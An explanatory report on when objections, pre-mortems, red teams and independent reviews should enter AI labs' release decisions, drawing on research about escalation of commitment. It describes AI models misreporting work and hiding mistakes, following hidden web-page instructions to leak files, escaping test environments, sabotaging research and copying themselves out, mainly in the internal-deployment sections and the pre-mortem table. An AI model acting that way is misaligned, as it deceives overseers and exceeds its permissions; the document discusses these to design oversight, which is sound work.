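# Where dissent should enter an AI deployment decision process

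## What is decided when an AI model is released, and who could object when?

An AI model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, build the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a lab offers a new model to the public, someone has to decide to release it. Similar decisions come earlier, when the lab starts an expensive round of training or lets its own staff use the model for real work. Each of these is a go/no-go decision, which determines whether a model may pass to its next stage.

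Labs attach such decisions to gates. A gate is a point in development that a model may not pass until named people have approved it, and a sign-off is the recorded approval of the person or body with authority over that gate. Dissent is a reasoned objection to what a group is about to do, made to people who can change it. Casual complaints and general unease about AI do not count. A lab can invite dissent at the start of a project, throughout it, or only just before launch, and people disagree about which works.

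The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it commit to deciding whether to proceed with a model's development, release and use based on whether they judge the risks acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025).

### One model, from plan to release

Suppose a lab wants to build a model called Heron. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by independent experts, divides the work into data collection, pre-training, post-training, system integration, deployment and monitoring, and notes that these steps often overlap. Identifying where someone could object requires a slightly different list.

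Heron starts as a budget and a planning document. The lab's leaders decide how much computing power to spend, what the model should be able to do and roughly when it should ship. Heron cannot be tested before it exists, so all the evidence is indirect: the previous model's behaviour, small trial runs and forecasts. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code, calls for each developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has yet reached. At this stage, a researcher can object that the lab has no safeguard for what Heron will probably be able to do. The safety team can also object if someone shows it the plan, and the board can refuse to fund it. Most outsiders do not know that a plan exists. Labs do sometimes hold back at this stage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*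 (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model in late 2026.

The lab then pre-trains Heron on an enormous quantity of text, pictures and other material for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs the lab wants and penalising ones it does not (reinforcement learning). The developers alternate between training and testing until Heron meets its specification. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

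During those months, the lab decides whether to continue the run, change it or stop. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it stopped part of its training for two weeks that year. The lab can already run some tests on a half-trained Heron, so it now has some evidence, though it is patchy. The European Commission chapter calls for quick evaluations at trigger points, which a developer may define by elapsed time, computing power used or stage of development. The engineers and researchers watching the run are best placed to object, but many of them have spent a year on it. That puts them at obvious risk of escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course because much has already gone into it.

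Next, the lab deploys Heron internally, which means that its own staff and systems use the model, before or without a public release. Heron might now write the company's software, read its internal messages and help to design Heron's successor. The lab decides who may use it, for what, and with which permissions. Heron is doing real work for the first time, and real work turns up problems that tests do not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of one model exposed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Many more people inside the lab could now object, because anyone who uses Heron may see it misbehave, but they may not know where to take an objection.

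Before release, specialists test whether Heron could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether its safeguards hold when users try to get round them. Outside testers may also get access. A developer following the EU Code must complete a full risk assessment by this point. A lab may organise the results as a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, but for AI they remain an ambition. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documents should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, well before anyone proposes a release.

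At sign-off, somebody reads all this and decides whether to release Heron fully, release it to a few customers first, add safeguards, wait, or not release it. An internal committee or the board can object, as can an outside reviewer if the lab has asked for one. They have more evidence about Heron than at any earlier stage but less time, and there is usually a launch date by now.

After release anyone can object, including customers, journalists and regulators. The lab watches how people use Heron and decides whether to restrict it, update it or take it down. The lab can switch Heron off if it offers the model as an online service, but if it has published the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, people will have downloaded copies that nobody can recall.

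### Why release is not the only decision that matters

Public argument about AI safety long concentrated on the decision to release a model to the public. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected to this focus in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). METR reasoned that testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the main risk falls on the people who buy and use them, whereas a powerful AI model can harm the public before it is released. Thieves may steal the weights, or a few employees may misuse the model in secret. The model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's hardware, and it could do so even during training. A lab can end the danger from internal use by stopping that use, but halting the project does not remove the risk of theft, because the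 weights can be stolen once they exist.

METR considered tests before release probably necessary but certainly insufficient. It also wanted labs to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to check for dangerous capabilities before employees used it widely.

The risk that a model will cause harm before its release is harder to dismiss as speculation now than it was in early 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in 2026, models it was testing internally got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A pre-launch review, however good, comes too late to prevent that kind of harm.

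Internal deployment also escapes the pressure of a public launch. Companies often fix a product's faults when outsiders can see them, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with internal use, which produces no such signals. It also makes a comparison with medicine, where a drug company must send the American regulator its trial protocols and results before and during testing, so the regulator is already looking when the risks are least understood. No equivalent requirement exists for a model like Heron. The vocabulary is another obstacle, because people often take "deployment" to mean public release, although *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, found that in most cases the word could cover more than that.

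Some of the evidence about Heron will emerge only once employees use it, so the lab shouldn't simply withhold it until all the evidence is in. OpenAI found its model's unexpected failures because a small number of employees were using it under monitoring, and the company could pause access and fix what it found. The person who approves internal deployment is therefore deciding partly whether to take a risk and partly whether to learn about it, and anyone who objects has to consider both.

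### Three ways to arrange an objection

A lab that wants its decisions challenged can wait for someone to object, or it can arrange for someone to do so. Most of the evidence in the following chapters concerns three ways of arranging this.

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. Heron's developers might meet before training begins, suppose that it is two years later and the launch has been a disaster, and each write a short history of what went wrong. Because the exercise assumes the failure, participants can explain it without having to oppose the project.

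A devil's advocate is someone the group assigns to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person believes. The lab could give one of Heron's engineers the role for a single meeting or for the whole project. Authentic dissent, by contrast, comes from someone who believes the objection. An engineer might say "We cannot monitor this model well enough to let staff use it" because she was assigned to object or because the problem seriously worries her, and her colleagues will probably respond differently if they know which.

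In an independent review, people who did not build the model and do not report to those who did examine the case for release. This review tends to come at the end because a case for release has to exist before anyone can examine it. Outside scrutiny can start earlier if a lab admits embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the lab during development with some of the access an employee has. Anthropic's chief executive has called on all labs to admit them, and his own company has begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

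Labs also use red teams, a term that can be confusing here. A red team is a group that attacks a plan, an assessment or a system to find its weaknesses. In AI the target is usually the model. Suppose Heron's red team gets it to write working instructions for breaking into a hospital's network in 4 attempts out of 100. That result is useful, but it is not yet an objection to the launch. Two people can accept it and still disagree about whether to launch. They might disagree, for example, about whether 4 in 100 is tolerable if a separate filter catches most such answers, or if a rival's model already on sale does it 10 times in 100.

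A red team finds facts, and a dissenter argues about what follows from them. A lab can have an excellent red team and no dissent if the findings go into an appendix and everyone approves the release. It can also have strong dissent with no new findings, as when someone points out that all the tests measured the wrong thing. A red team is also dissenting when it attacks the lab's argument for releasing Heron, rather than Heron itself, because it is then challenging the decision.

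### Timing, independence and authority

People who say that a lab needs "more challenge" may be talking about timing, independence or authority. Timing is the stage at which an objection reaches the people who decide. Independence is how free the objector is from the people whose work is in question, for instance whether they pay her or write her appraisal. Authority is how much the objection can affect the decision. With the least authority, the objector only gets a hearing. With more, her objection can require a written answer, delay the model's release, or stop it.

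The same objection can have very different chances of changing a release decision, depending on when it is raised and on the objector's independence and authority. Suppose an outside assessor reads Heron's safety case in the week before launch and concludes that the monitoring is too weak. Her contract entitles her to write a report, which the chief executive is free to ignore. She is independent, but she is late and has no authority. Inviting her to the planning meeting instead, on the same contract, would change only the timing. If she were still reviewing in launch week but worked for the executive who runs the Heron project, she would lose her independence. If she stayed outside the company and reviewed in launch week, but Heron could not ship without her signature, she would gain authority.

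Real arrangements mix these properties too. In the model safety framework that METR (2025) published, outside assessment "may inform decisions", so the assessors are independent but have no authority. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership may approve or reject. OpenAI has also proposed giving several senior managers a veto each over a training run, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The veto would give them authority at an early stage, but some of them would be in charge of the training they were judging.

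The properties also tend to occur together, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Early objectors are mostly colleagues, because hardly anyone else knows about the project. Later objectors are more often outsiders who write a report but have no vote. If a launch-week review changes nothing, an outside observer can't tell whether the reviewers arrived too late or never had the power to change anything.

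## Why does the timing of an objection matter?

Some people favour late dissent because someone who objects to Heron in launch week knows much more about the model than someone who objected at the planning meeting. Others favour early dissent because by launch week the lab has spent most of the money and may have promised Heron to customers, so an objection is more expensive to act on and meets more resistance.

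### Evidence and the cost of change both grow

How much a critic gains by waiting depends on the flaw. Suppose the plan for Heron sets aside no money for monitoring the model once employees start to use it. Anyone who reads the plan can spot that, and waiting through a year of training would not strengthen the objection. Now suppose Heron behaves well on short tasks but leaves its mistakes out of its reports on tasks that last for days. Nobody could discover this before a working Heron existed, and perhaps nobody would until employees gave it tasks of that length. The failures that surprised OpenAI were found this way.

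More evidence helps a critic only if they have time to read it. A reviewer who receives 400 pages of test results on Monday and must report on Thursday may miss something that an engineer noticed in passing months earlier.

Problems get harder to fix as development proceeds. If a lab decides before training to keep detailed virology out of Heron's training data, it only has to change a filter. After training, it may have to retrain the model or add a safeguard that some users will try to get round.

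Some reluctance to change course late is sensible. Suppose the lab has spent $490 million on Heron and needs another $10 million to finish it. Finishing makes sense if the completed model will be worth more than $10 million, after allowing for any harm it may do, even if nobody would have begun a $500 million project for that return. Economists call the $490 million a sunk cost, meaning money that can't be recovered, and hold that it should not affect the choice. "We are nearly finished" can therefore be a good answer to a late objection, though in a meeting it sounds much like "we have already spent $490 million", which is not a good answer.

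### Do people persist because they have already paid?

The best-known evidence for escalation of commitment is an experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. He asked about 240 business undergraduates to play the finance chief of a company with falling earnings. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, all of which had to go to one of two divisions. Half the students chose the division themselves, and half read that somebody else had chosen it. Some students then read that, five years later, the chosen division was still losing money while the other had recovered, and the rest read the reverse. All of them now had $20 million to split between the divisions however they liked.

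*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that students who had chosen which division to fund put 64.8% of the next round of money, about $13 million, back into that division after bad news, but only 46.0% after good news. The gap was smaller among students who had inherited someone else's choice. The usual explanation is that people responsible for a failing decision spend more on it in the hope of proving it right. If AI labs worked this way, poor test results in the last month could make Heron's sponsors more eager to launch.

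Other researchers have had trouble getting the same result. Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's case materials and changed the subject from research to advertising, and later to product design. They made seven comparisons with 365 people, all of whom had made the first choice themselves. In five, people who got bad news reinvested slightly less than people who got good news, which is the opposite of escalation. In the other two, people who got bad news reinvested more, as Staw had found, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues also cite Singer and Singer's earlier attempt to repeat the condition in which Staw had found his strongest effect. Its 96 participants reinvested 46% of the money, compared with 64.8% in Staw's study.

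Armstrong and colleagues also argued that the original experiment, even if repeatable, could not show that people decided badly. Staw's students did not have enough information to work out which division would earn more from the next dollar, so they could reasonably back either. The experiment therefore showed only that people treated losing and winning projects differently.

A more recent attempt to replicate Staw's result also failed. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) translated his scenario into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants gave more money to whichever product was doing well, and whether they had made the first choice made no detectable difference. Staw had asked the students who chose for themselves to write a short justification, but Białek and colleagues dropped this step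 because they thought it muddied the result. Managers in a lab write justifications all the time, so the omission might matter here.

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose researchers registered their plan before collecting data, however, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on Staw's article *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a 2022 replication with mixed results alongside the failed Polish replication.

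There is better support for the weaker claim that people are more willing to continue a project once they have put money into it. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 62 samples in which people decided whether to carry on with a project. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.27 to 0.62. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who had already paid was keener to continue than about two-thirds of those who had not. The effect was larger when a long time separated the first decision from the later one, as it would for a team that has worked on Heron for a year.

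Most of those studies used hypothetical stories, only three samples consisted of non-students who knew economics well, and the results varied widely. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, gave people a two-stage investment task and did not find the standard bias. Białek and colleagues describe work by the same three economists in which the same participants honoured sunk costs in hypothetical stories but did the reverse in an actual task. The stories may therefore exaggerate the problem, although Roth and colleagues found a stronger effect in surveys and field studies than in scenario experiments.

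That review cites a 1990 finding by Garland that people grew steadily more willing to put more into a project as the share of its budget already spent rose. A late objector should therefore expect resistance. But a project that has used 90% of its budget is usually close to completion, and some researchers think that closeness explains much of what others have attributed to sunk costs. Wanting to finish may be rational, as with Heron's last $10 million.

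A manager may also persist because of what other people will think. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments with 3,888 participants, which found that people place more trust in decision makers who stick with a course of action. An executive who privately agrees with a late objection to Heron might still hesitate to stop the launch if that would make her look unreliable.

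Past spending probably makes a lab somewhat more willing to continue. It is much less certain that bad news makes the people responsible increase their commitment, and nobody should design a release process on the assumption that it always does. A lab can also address the other causes of resistance, for instance by keeping launch dates provisional.

### Groups can settle before they have shared what they know

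Resistance to an objection can set in early, before anyone has spent much. In a hidden profile, a group's combined information favours one option, but each member's own share leads them to prefer another. Stasser and Titus (1985) created one in a simulated political caucus. Each member read descriptions of the candidates that left out some information and were slanted against the best candidate. Together, the members had enough information to correct the slant, but the groups chose the candidate whom the largest number of members had preferred at the start. The experimenters tested what members remembered before and after the discussion, and found that talking had tended to preserve the distorted picture.

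This can happen even when nobody is keeping a secret, as an invented example shows. Four managers must decide whether to launch Heron now or wait a month. They all know the same three facts in favour of launching, and each also knows one fact in favour of waiting that the others don't. Each manager therefore prefers to launch, having seen three reasons to launch and one to wait. If they pooled their facts and gave each one equal weight, they would prefer to wait, because they would have four reasons to wait and three to launch.

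If each of the four managers has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact they all know has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of coming up, while a fact only one of them knows has a 30% chance. The chance that all four reasons to wait come up, when each is known to only one manager, is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The managers will mostly tell each other what they already knew and leave feeling that their views were confirmed.

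People in labs often know things that none of their colleagues know. For example, only one engineer may have read the logs from a strange test run, and only one member of the policy team may know what a big customer plans to do with the model. They may not think of these facts as objections, because neither person can see what the facts imply together.

Voting can make matters worse. In experiments published in 1988 and 1989, the psychologist James Davis and colleagues had mock juries take nonbinding straw polls. They varied the order in which jurors voted and whether the poll came early or late. Some jurors changed sides after hearing a run of votes the other way. A show of hands at the start of the Heron meeting would show everyone which side was winning before the engineer had mentioned her logs, and she might then decide they weren't worth mentioning. A poll near the end lets her speak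 first, although there may be little time left to discuss what she said.

Jurors in a mock trial have no careers to protect, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in a real company. Still, asking people what they know before asking what they prefer is a sensible precaution that takes little effort. It applies within a single meeting as much as over a year-long project. Psychologists have also tested whether a dissenter in the group helps bring out the missing facts.

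### A simple formula for the trade-off

The gains and losses from waiting can go into one line:

expected benefit = p × d × a × (L − c)

Here p is the chance that Heron has a serious flaw, d is the chance that the challenge finds the flaw if it exists, and a is the chance that the lab acts on the finding. L is the loss that the lab averts by acting, and c is the cost of the repair. Multiplying p, d and a gives the chance that the challenge leads to a repair, and L − c is the net value of that repair.

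The following figures are invented. Suppose that Heron has a 20% chance of a serious flaw (p = 0.2) and that the flaw would do 100 units of damage (L = 100). A critic who objects at the planning stage has little evidence, but the lab is willing to listen and the repair takes little work. In launch week, the critic has plenty of evidence, but the lab is reluctant to listen and the repair takes a lot of work.

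| When the challenge comes | Chance of finding the flaw (d) | Chance the lab acts (a) | Cost of repair (c) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.7 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Late | 0.8 | 0.4 | 20 | 5.1 |
| Late, with a veto | 0.8 | 0.9 | 20 | 11.5 |

For the early challenge, the calculation is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 98 = 5.3. Without a veto, the middle challenge does best, but not by much. If the early critic had a 40% chance of finding the flaw instead of 30%, the early challenge would come first, at 7.1. A calculation like this can't prove that mid-project dissent is best, because the ranking depends on the guesses used.

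The veto makes a far bigger difference. Suppose Heron cannot ship without the late reviewer's signature, and that this raises the chance of action from 0.4 to 0.9. The chance stays below 1 because the reviewer might give way under pressure, or the chief executive might replace her. The expected benefit more than doubles, to 11.5, although she arrives in the same week with the same evidence and the repair costs just as much. Even without a full veto, her objection would have a higher expected benefit than the middle challenge if the lab acted on slightly more than half of her findings.

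Comparing a late critic who has a veto with earlier critics who have less power would be unfair, so suppose the lab acted on 90% of findings at every stage. The early challenge would then be worth 5.3, the middle one 8.3 and the late one 11.5. On these figures, late review is weak mainly because the lab is free to ignore it, and only partly because of the penalty for late repairs. That penalty would have to rise from 20 to about 43 before the late challenge was worth less than the middle one.

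These figures may not hold for real labs. If fixing Heron's flaw meant repeating the whole training run, c could easily exceed 43. If the flaw was obvious from the planning document, the early critic would have had as good a chance of finding it as anyone.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that none of the damage has happened when the challenge takes place, but internal use may have caused some of it by launch week. Suppose 40 of the 100 units of damage would occur while Heron's developers were using it themselves. The late reviewer could then prevent at most 60 units. Even with her veto, the expected benefit would drop to 5.8, which is less than that of the middle challenge without a veto. A lab that relies on a powerful final reviewer therefore also needs a gate before internal deployment, where someone has the authority to block it.

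The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a critic objects to a model that has no serious flaw and the lab may then delay or cancel something useful. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish persisting with a failing project, which the formula does count, from abandoning a promising one too soon. Their experiments with innovation managers showed that these two past mistakes had different effects on how far managers escalated their commitment to the next project.

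To include false alarms, suppose that the late reviewer wrongly objects to one sound model in four, and that each needless delay causes a loss of 30. Heron has an 80% chance of being sound, so with a veto the expected loss from false alarms is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.9 × 30, or 5.4. This reduces the net benefit of her review from 11.5 to 6.1. Without the veto, the expected loss would be only 2.4, because the lab would ignore most false alarms, and the net benefit would be 2.7.

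So the veto is still worth having in this case, but it magnifies the effects of the reviewer's errors as well as her good judgement. If she wrongly objected to more than about half of all sound models, the lab would be better off without her review, and a veto would only make things worse. This assumes that the lab is as likely to act on a bad objection as on a good one. A lab that could tell them apart would have less need to give anyone a veto, though it would have to be honest with itself about which objections it found inconvenient.

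People will also behave differently once a veto exists. Heron's developers might take more care from the start, knowing that somebody can stop the launch, which would lower p. Or they might tell the reviewer less. If her chance of finding the flaw fell from 0.8 to below about 0.45, her veto would be worth less than the middle challenge without a veto. So a reviewer's right to see the evidence may matter as much as her right to refuse to sign.

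The formula also treats each challenge as if it were the only one. If a lab holds several in sequence, it can't add up their separate benefits, because earlier critics will already have caught some of the flaws that later ones would have found.

### Releases that a lab cannot take back

The value of the last gate depends on what the lab can do after it. If Heron is a hosted model, customers use it online while the lab keeps the weights. The lab keeps collecting evidence after launch and can tighten a filter the same afternoon or withdraw the model. If the lab publishes the weights instead, it can only release a corrected version afterward, and people who like the flawed one have no reason to switch. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

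Suppose that quickly withdrawing a hosted Heron would reduce the damage from 100 to 40. The expected benefit of the final reviewer's veto then falls from 11.5 to 2.9, because most of the damage she would have prevented can be prevented later. For published weights, the benefit stays at 11.5. These figures make the hosted release look better than it is, because they leave out the burden of taking the model down or repairing it afterwards, but the direction of the difference is right. The less a lab can undo a release, the more it should spend on the last review beforehand, and the stronger the case for letting the reviewer stop the release.

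Withdrawal has limits even for a hosted model. Somebody has to notice the problem first, and switching Heron off will not undo a cyberattack it has already helped carry out. Customers who have built products on the model will complain if they lose access, so a lab can be as reluctant to withdraw a model as to delay its release.

A lab that intends to publish a model's weights can host the model first. A few months of use by real customers will produce evidence that no earlier test could supply, and the lab can still change its mind during that time. But the review before the hosted launch is then not enough. The lab needs a second go/no-go decision before it publishes the weights, in which someone with the authority to refuse reviews the new evidence.

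## Does imagining failure at the start reveal problems in time?

In the last chapter's invented example, early objections cost the least to act on. But raising one at the start of a project is awkward. McKinsey Quarterly notes that team members tend to get on best then, so anyone who brings up problems can seem disloyal. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem to get round this difficulty.

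### How a pre-mortem runs

Klein (2007) described the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem*, a two-page article for managers. A team holds its pre-mortem at the beginning of a project, once everyone has heard the plan. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason that nobody else has given, until all the reasons are on record. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

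Klein describes a pre-mortem on software for military air planners. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would not fit easily on some laptops used in the field, so people who needed quick answers would wait hours for them. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. During the kickoff meeting, different people had known about the problem and the solution, much as in Stasser and Titus's hidden profiles.

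At an ordinary planning meeting, an engineer who doubts that the lab can monitor Heron has to contradict the people who want to build it. In a pre-mortem, everyone has accepted the failure for the sake of argument, so she is only helping to explain it, and a good explanation earns her credit. Newcomers at most meetings feel pressure to keep quiet, but McDermott (2023), who was a new graduate when Klein ran the exercise, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged in the room.

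The order of the steps probably helps too. People write before anyone speaks, so early speakers can't sway what they write, and because nobody may repeat a reason, the group soon runs out of the ones everybody shares. The last chapter's four managers had less than a 1% chance of mentioning all four of their reasons to wait. If writing first raised each manager's chance of mentioning their reason from 30% to 80%, the group would hear all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 80% is a guess, and it assumes that each manager realises that what they know could explain a failure.

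A pre-mortem gives the critics neither independence nor authority, because they are the people who will build the model and the project manager decides what to do with their list of possible failures.

### Does it find 30% more causes?

Klein cited one study for the method, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, it showed that people get 30% better at naming the right reasons for an outcome if they first imagine that it has already happened. The Alliance for Decision Education changes the figure's meaning when it tells teams that people who use this technique have a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes.

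Collins points out in *The premortem* that Mitchell and colleagues measured something more modest. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who would have listed ten reasons for Heron's failure might therefore list thirteen, and the extra three could include the one that matters or add nothing useful.

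That comparison both moves the event into the past and removes any doubt that it happened. Certainty seems the likelier cause of the extra reasons. Looking back had only a small effect in Rollier and Turner's *Creativity in Strategic Planning* (1992), which tested 64 people with an average of 20 years in business. Each participant wrote plans for two small companies, once looking ahead and once imagining that six years had passed and the company had done well. They wrote 11% more planning statements when looking back (15.0 on average, against 13.5). Two retired corporate planners rated the looking-back statements no better on average.

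Rollier and Turner's participants also listed conditions the company should watch in case its strategy had to change. They listed 2.5 when looking back and 2.6 when looking ahead. These planners were explaining success, so the experiment did not test the pre-mortem. Still, it gives no reason to expect that people who look back from an imagined future will think of more warning signs unless someone asks for them separately.

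If certainty is what helps, the leader's wording matters. Opening the session with "Suppose Heron runs into some trouble" is gentler but may well be less effective.

### Trials of the method itself

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared the pre-mortem with other kinds of criticism by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some critiqued the plan, some listed its pros and cons, some listed only cons, some did a pre-mortem, and a control group did none of these. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any of the alternatives, according to the study's abstract (in *Proceedings Book of Abstracts*, edited by French, Tomaszewski and Zobel). Collins says the drop was about twice as large as the drop from listing pros and cons or only cons.

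Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found something similar with 53 students and a plan for responding to a university security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the exercise alone or in a group made no detectable difference, though a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

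Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Neither experiment shows whether the doubts were justified, and Klein had an interest in the success of his own method.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring accuracy, in an experiment that Collins describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to fit a torpedo with a fuse that would detonate it near its target instead of on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which unlikely but serious problems the original planners had missed. Teams that held a pre-mortem identified more of those problems than teams that brainstormed. A panel that judged the work blind also credited them with more risks that were both creative and plausible. This is the best support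 for the idea that a pre-mortem finds real causes, but it rests on one scenario and at most 25 teams, and the engineers broadly understood the technology.

Only one of these trials followed teams as they carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 student officer cadets did six outdoor challenges in small teams, using a quick pre-mortem on half and their usual plan check on the rest. With the pre-mortem, they made better plans and fewer errors, got stuck on one approach less often, and took no more time overall. But the cadets could see within minutes whether a plan had worked, while Heron's developers might wait a year.

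The largest set of studies is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made people less confident, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, but did not make them more likely to try to improve their results.

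Those participants were working alone on personal goals, and a team whose manager has to go through the list might do better. But Klein's own examples have the same weakness. At one large company, an executive blamed the imagined failure of a billion-dollar project on interest fading when the chief executive retired, and another blamed a government agency for revising its policies. In an AI lab the equivalent would be "a rival launched first", which might be true, but nobody in the room can do much about it.

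People who use pre-mortems tend to speak well of them. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend the technique for national security planning. Miller led a red team that reviewed American military concepts from 2002 to 2007, and recalls that the team learned something new from the pre-mortem in every one of a couple of dozen reviews. But a long enough list of possible reasons for failure will nearly always contain something new, and the project may still fail.

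None of this research compared how often real projects failed with and without a pre-mortem. If 30% of projects normally failed and the exercise cut that to 20%, researchers would need about 290 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A lab that trains a few large models a year will never have that many of its own. The case for using pre-mortems there has to be that they take little effort and have some indirect evidence behind them, mostly from students and short tasks.

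### A pre-mortem for an AI agent

Suppose the lab wants Heron to be an agent, a model that can work on a computer by itself for hours, writing code, reading web pages and sending messages. Before training begins, eight people meet for an hour. The leader asks them to imagine that it is two years later and the lab has withdrawn Heron after a disaster. The table shows five reasons they might write down. For each reason, the team then adds a test, a person who must run it, and a condition for stopping. Klein's procedure leaves this step to the project manager. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the partly trained model.

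| Why Heron failed | Test | Owner | Condition for stopping | Knowable before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff ran more agents than the monitoring system could check | Run the monitor on the previous model at Heron's planned volume | Head of infrastructure | No internal deployment if the monitor checks fewer than 99% of sessions within an hour | Yes, from the budget |
| Heron reported success on tasks it had not completed | Give each checkpoint 200 tasks that nobody can complete honestly | Evaluation lead | Pause training after more than 4 false reports | Partly: the previous model may have the habit, but Heron's rate is unknown |
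| Heron followed instructions hidden in a web page and sent out a customer's files | Outside testers plant 500 hidden instructions | Product security lead | No access to customers' files if Heron follows more than 5 | Partly: the weakness is familiar, but the rate is unknown |
| Heron found a stray password and got out of its test environment | Plant fake passwords that set off an alarm | Head of security | Suspend every run with network access after one alarm | Partly: the stray password is, but not whether Heron would use it |
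| Heron could do something nobody had planned for, and a customer found out first | Forecast Heron's test scores before training and compare them at each checkpoint | Head of safety | No next stage if a score exceeds its forecast range, until someone outside the project has reviewed it | No, only that forecasts can be wrong |

A pre-mortem works best on problems like the monitoring one, which is already in the plan, is visible to anyone who compares two numbers, and can be fixed before training by changing a budget. A team in 2020 would have needed some imagination to think of the escape, but a team working after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 only has to remember that incident. Much of what looks like foresight in a pre-mortem will be memory of this kind, which is still useful because people forget things when they are excited about a plan.

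The team also has to choose the numbers carefully. Suppose a model could tolerably report false success on 1% of the impossible tasks, but not on 5%. With 200 tasks and a limit of 4 false reports, a model whose true rate is 5% exceeds the limit about 97% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 1% exceeds it about 5% of the time. Over ten checkpoints, though, a model that stays at 1% has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The lab could reduce this risk by repeating the test on 200 fresh tasks after a first breach and pausing only after a second. If nobody works this out beforehand, people will discover the problem at the first alarm, when they have every incentive to decide that the test is unreliable.

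### Abilities nobody has seen yet

The main limit of a pre-mortem is that it can reveal flaws in Heron itself much less reliably than flaws in the plan for it, because some of a model's abilities appear only during training. Nobody can write "Heron turned out to be able to do X" if nobody has thought of X, and a longer meeting or a better facilitator won't change that.

Even so, the team can decide in advance what evidence would change the plan. In the last row of the table, a large enough surprise is a reason to stop, whatever ability it involves. This condition would miss an ability that none of the lab's tests measures, because no result would exceed a forecast. The team could add a condition for internal use, such as a pause whenever the people monitoring Heron see something they cannot explain within two days.

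Agreeing on conditions early can also strengthen a late objection. Colleagues could argue for days over whether the red team's 4 successes in 100 against a hospital's network were tolerable. If they had agreed on a limit of 1 in 100 before seeing the result, a reviewer in launch week would only have to point to it. If such an agreement raised the chance that the lab acts on a late review from 40% to 60%, the value of that review would rise from 5.1 to 7.7 in the last chapter's invented figures, even if the meeting before training found no flaws.

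A limit chosen before training may turn out to be wrong, so the lab has to be able to change it. One sensible rule would let the team revise such conditions freely until the results arrive, and afterwards only with a written reason and the approval of someone outside the project. Outside approval matters because a condition that the project manager can waive alone doesn't constrain the project. A chief executive could still get round this rule, but she would have to do it openly.

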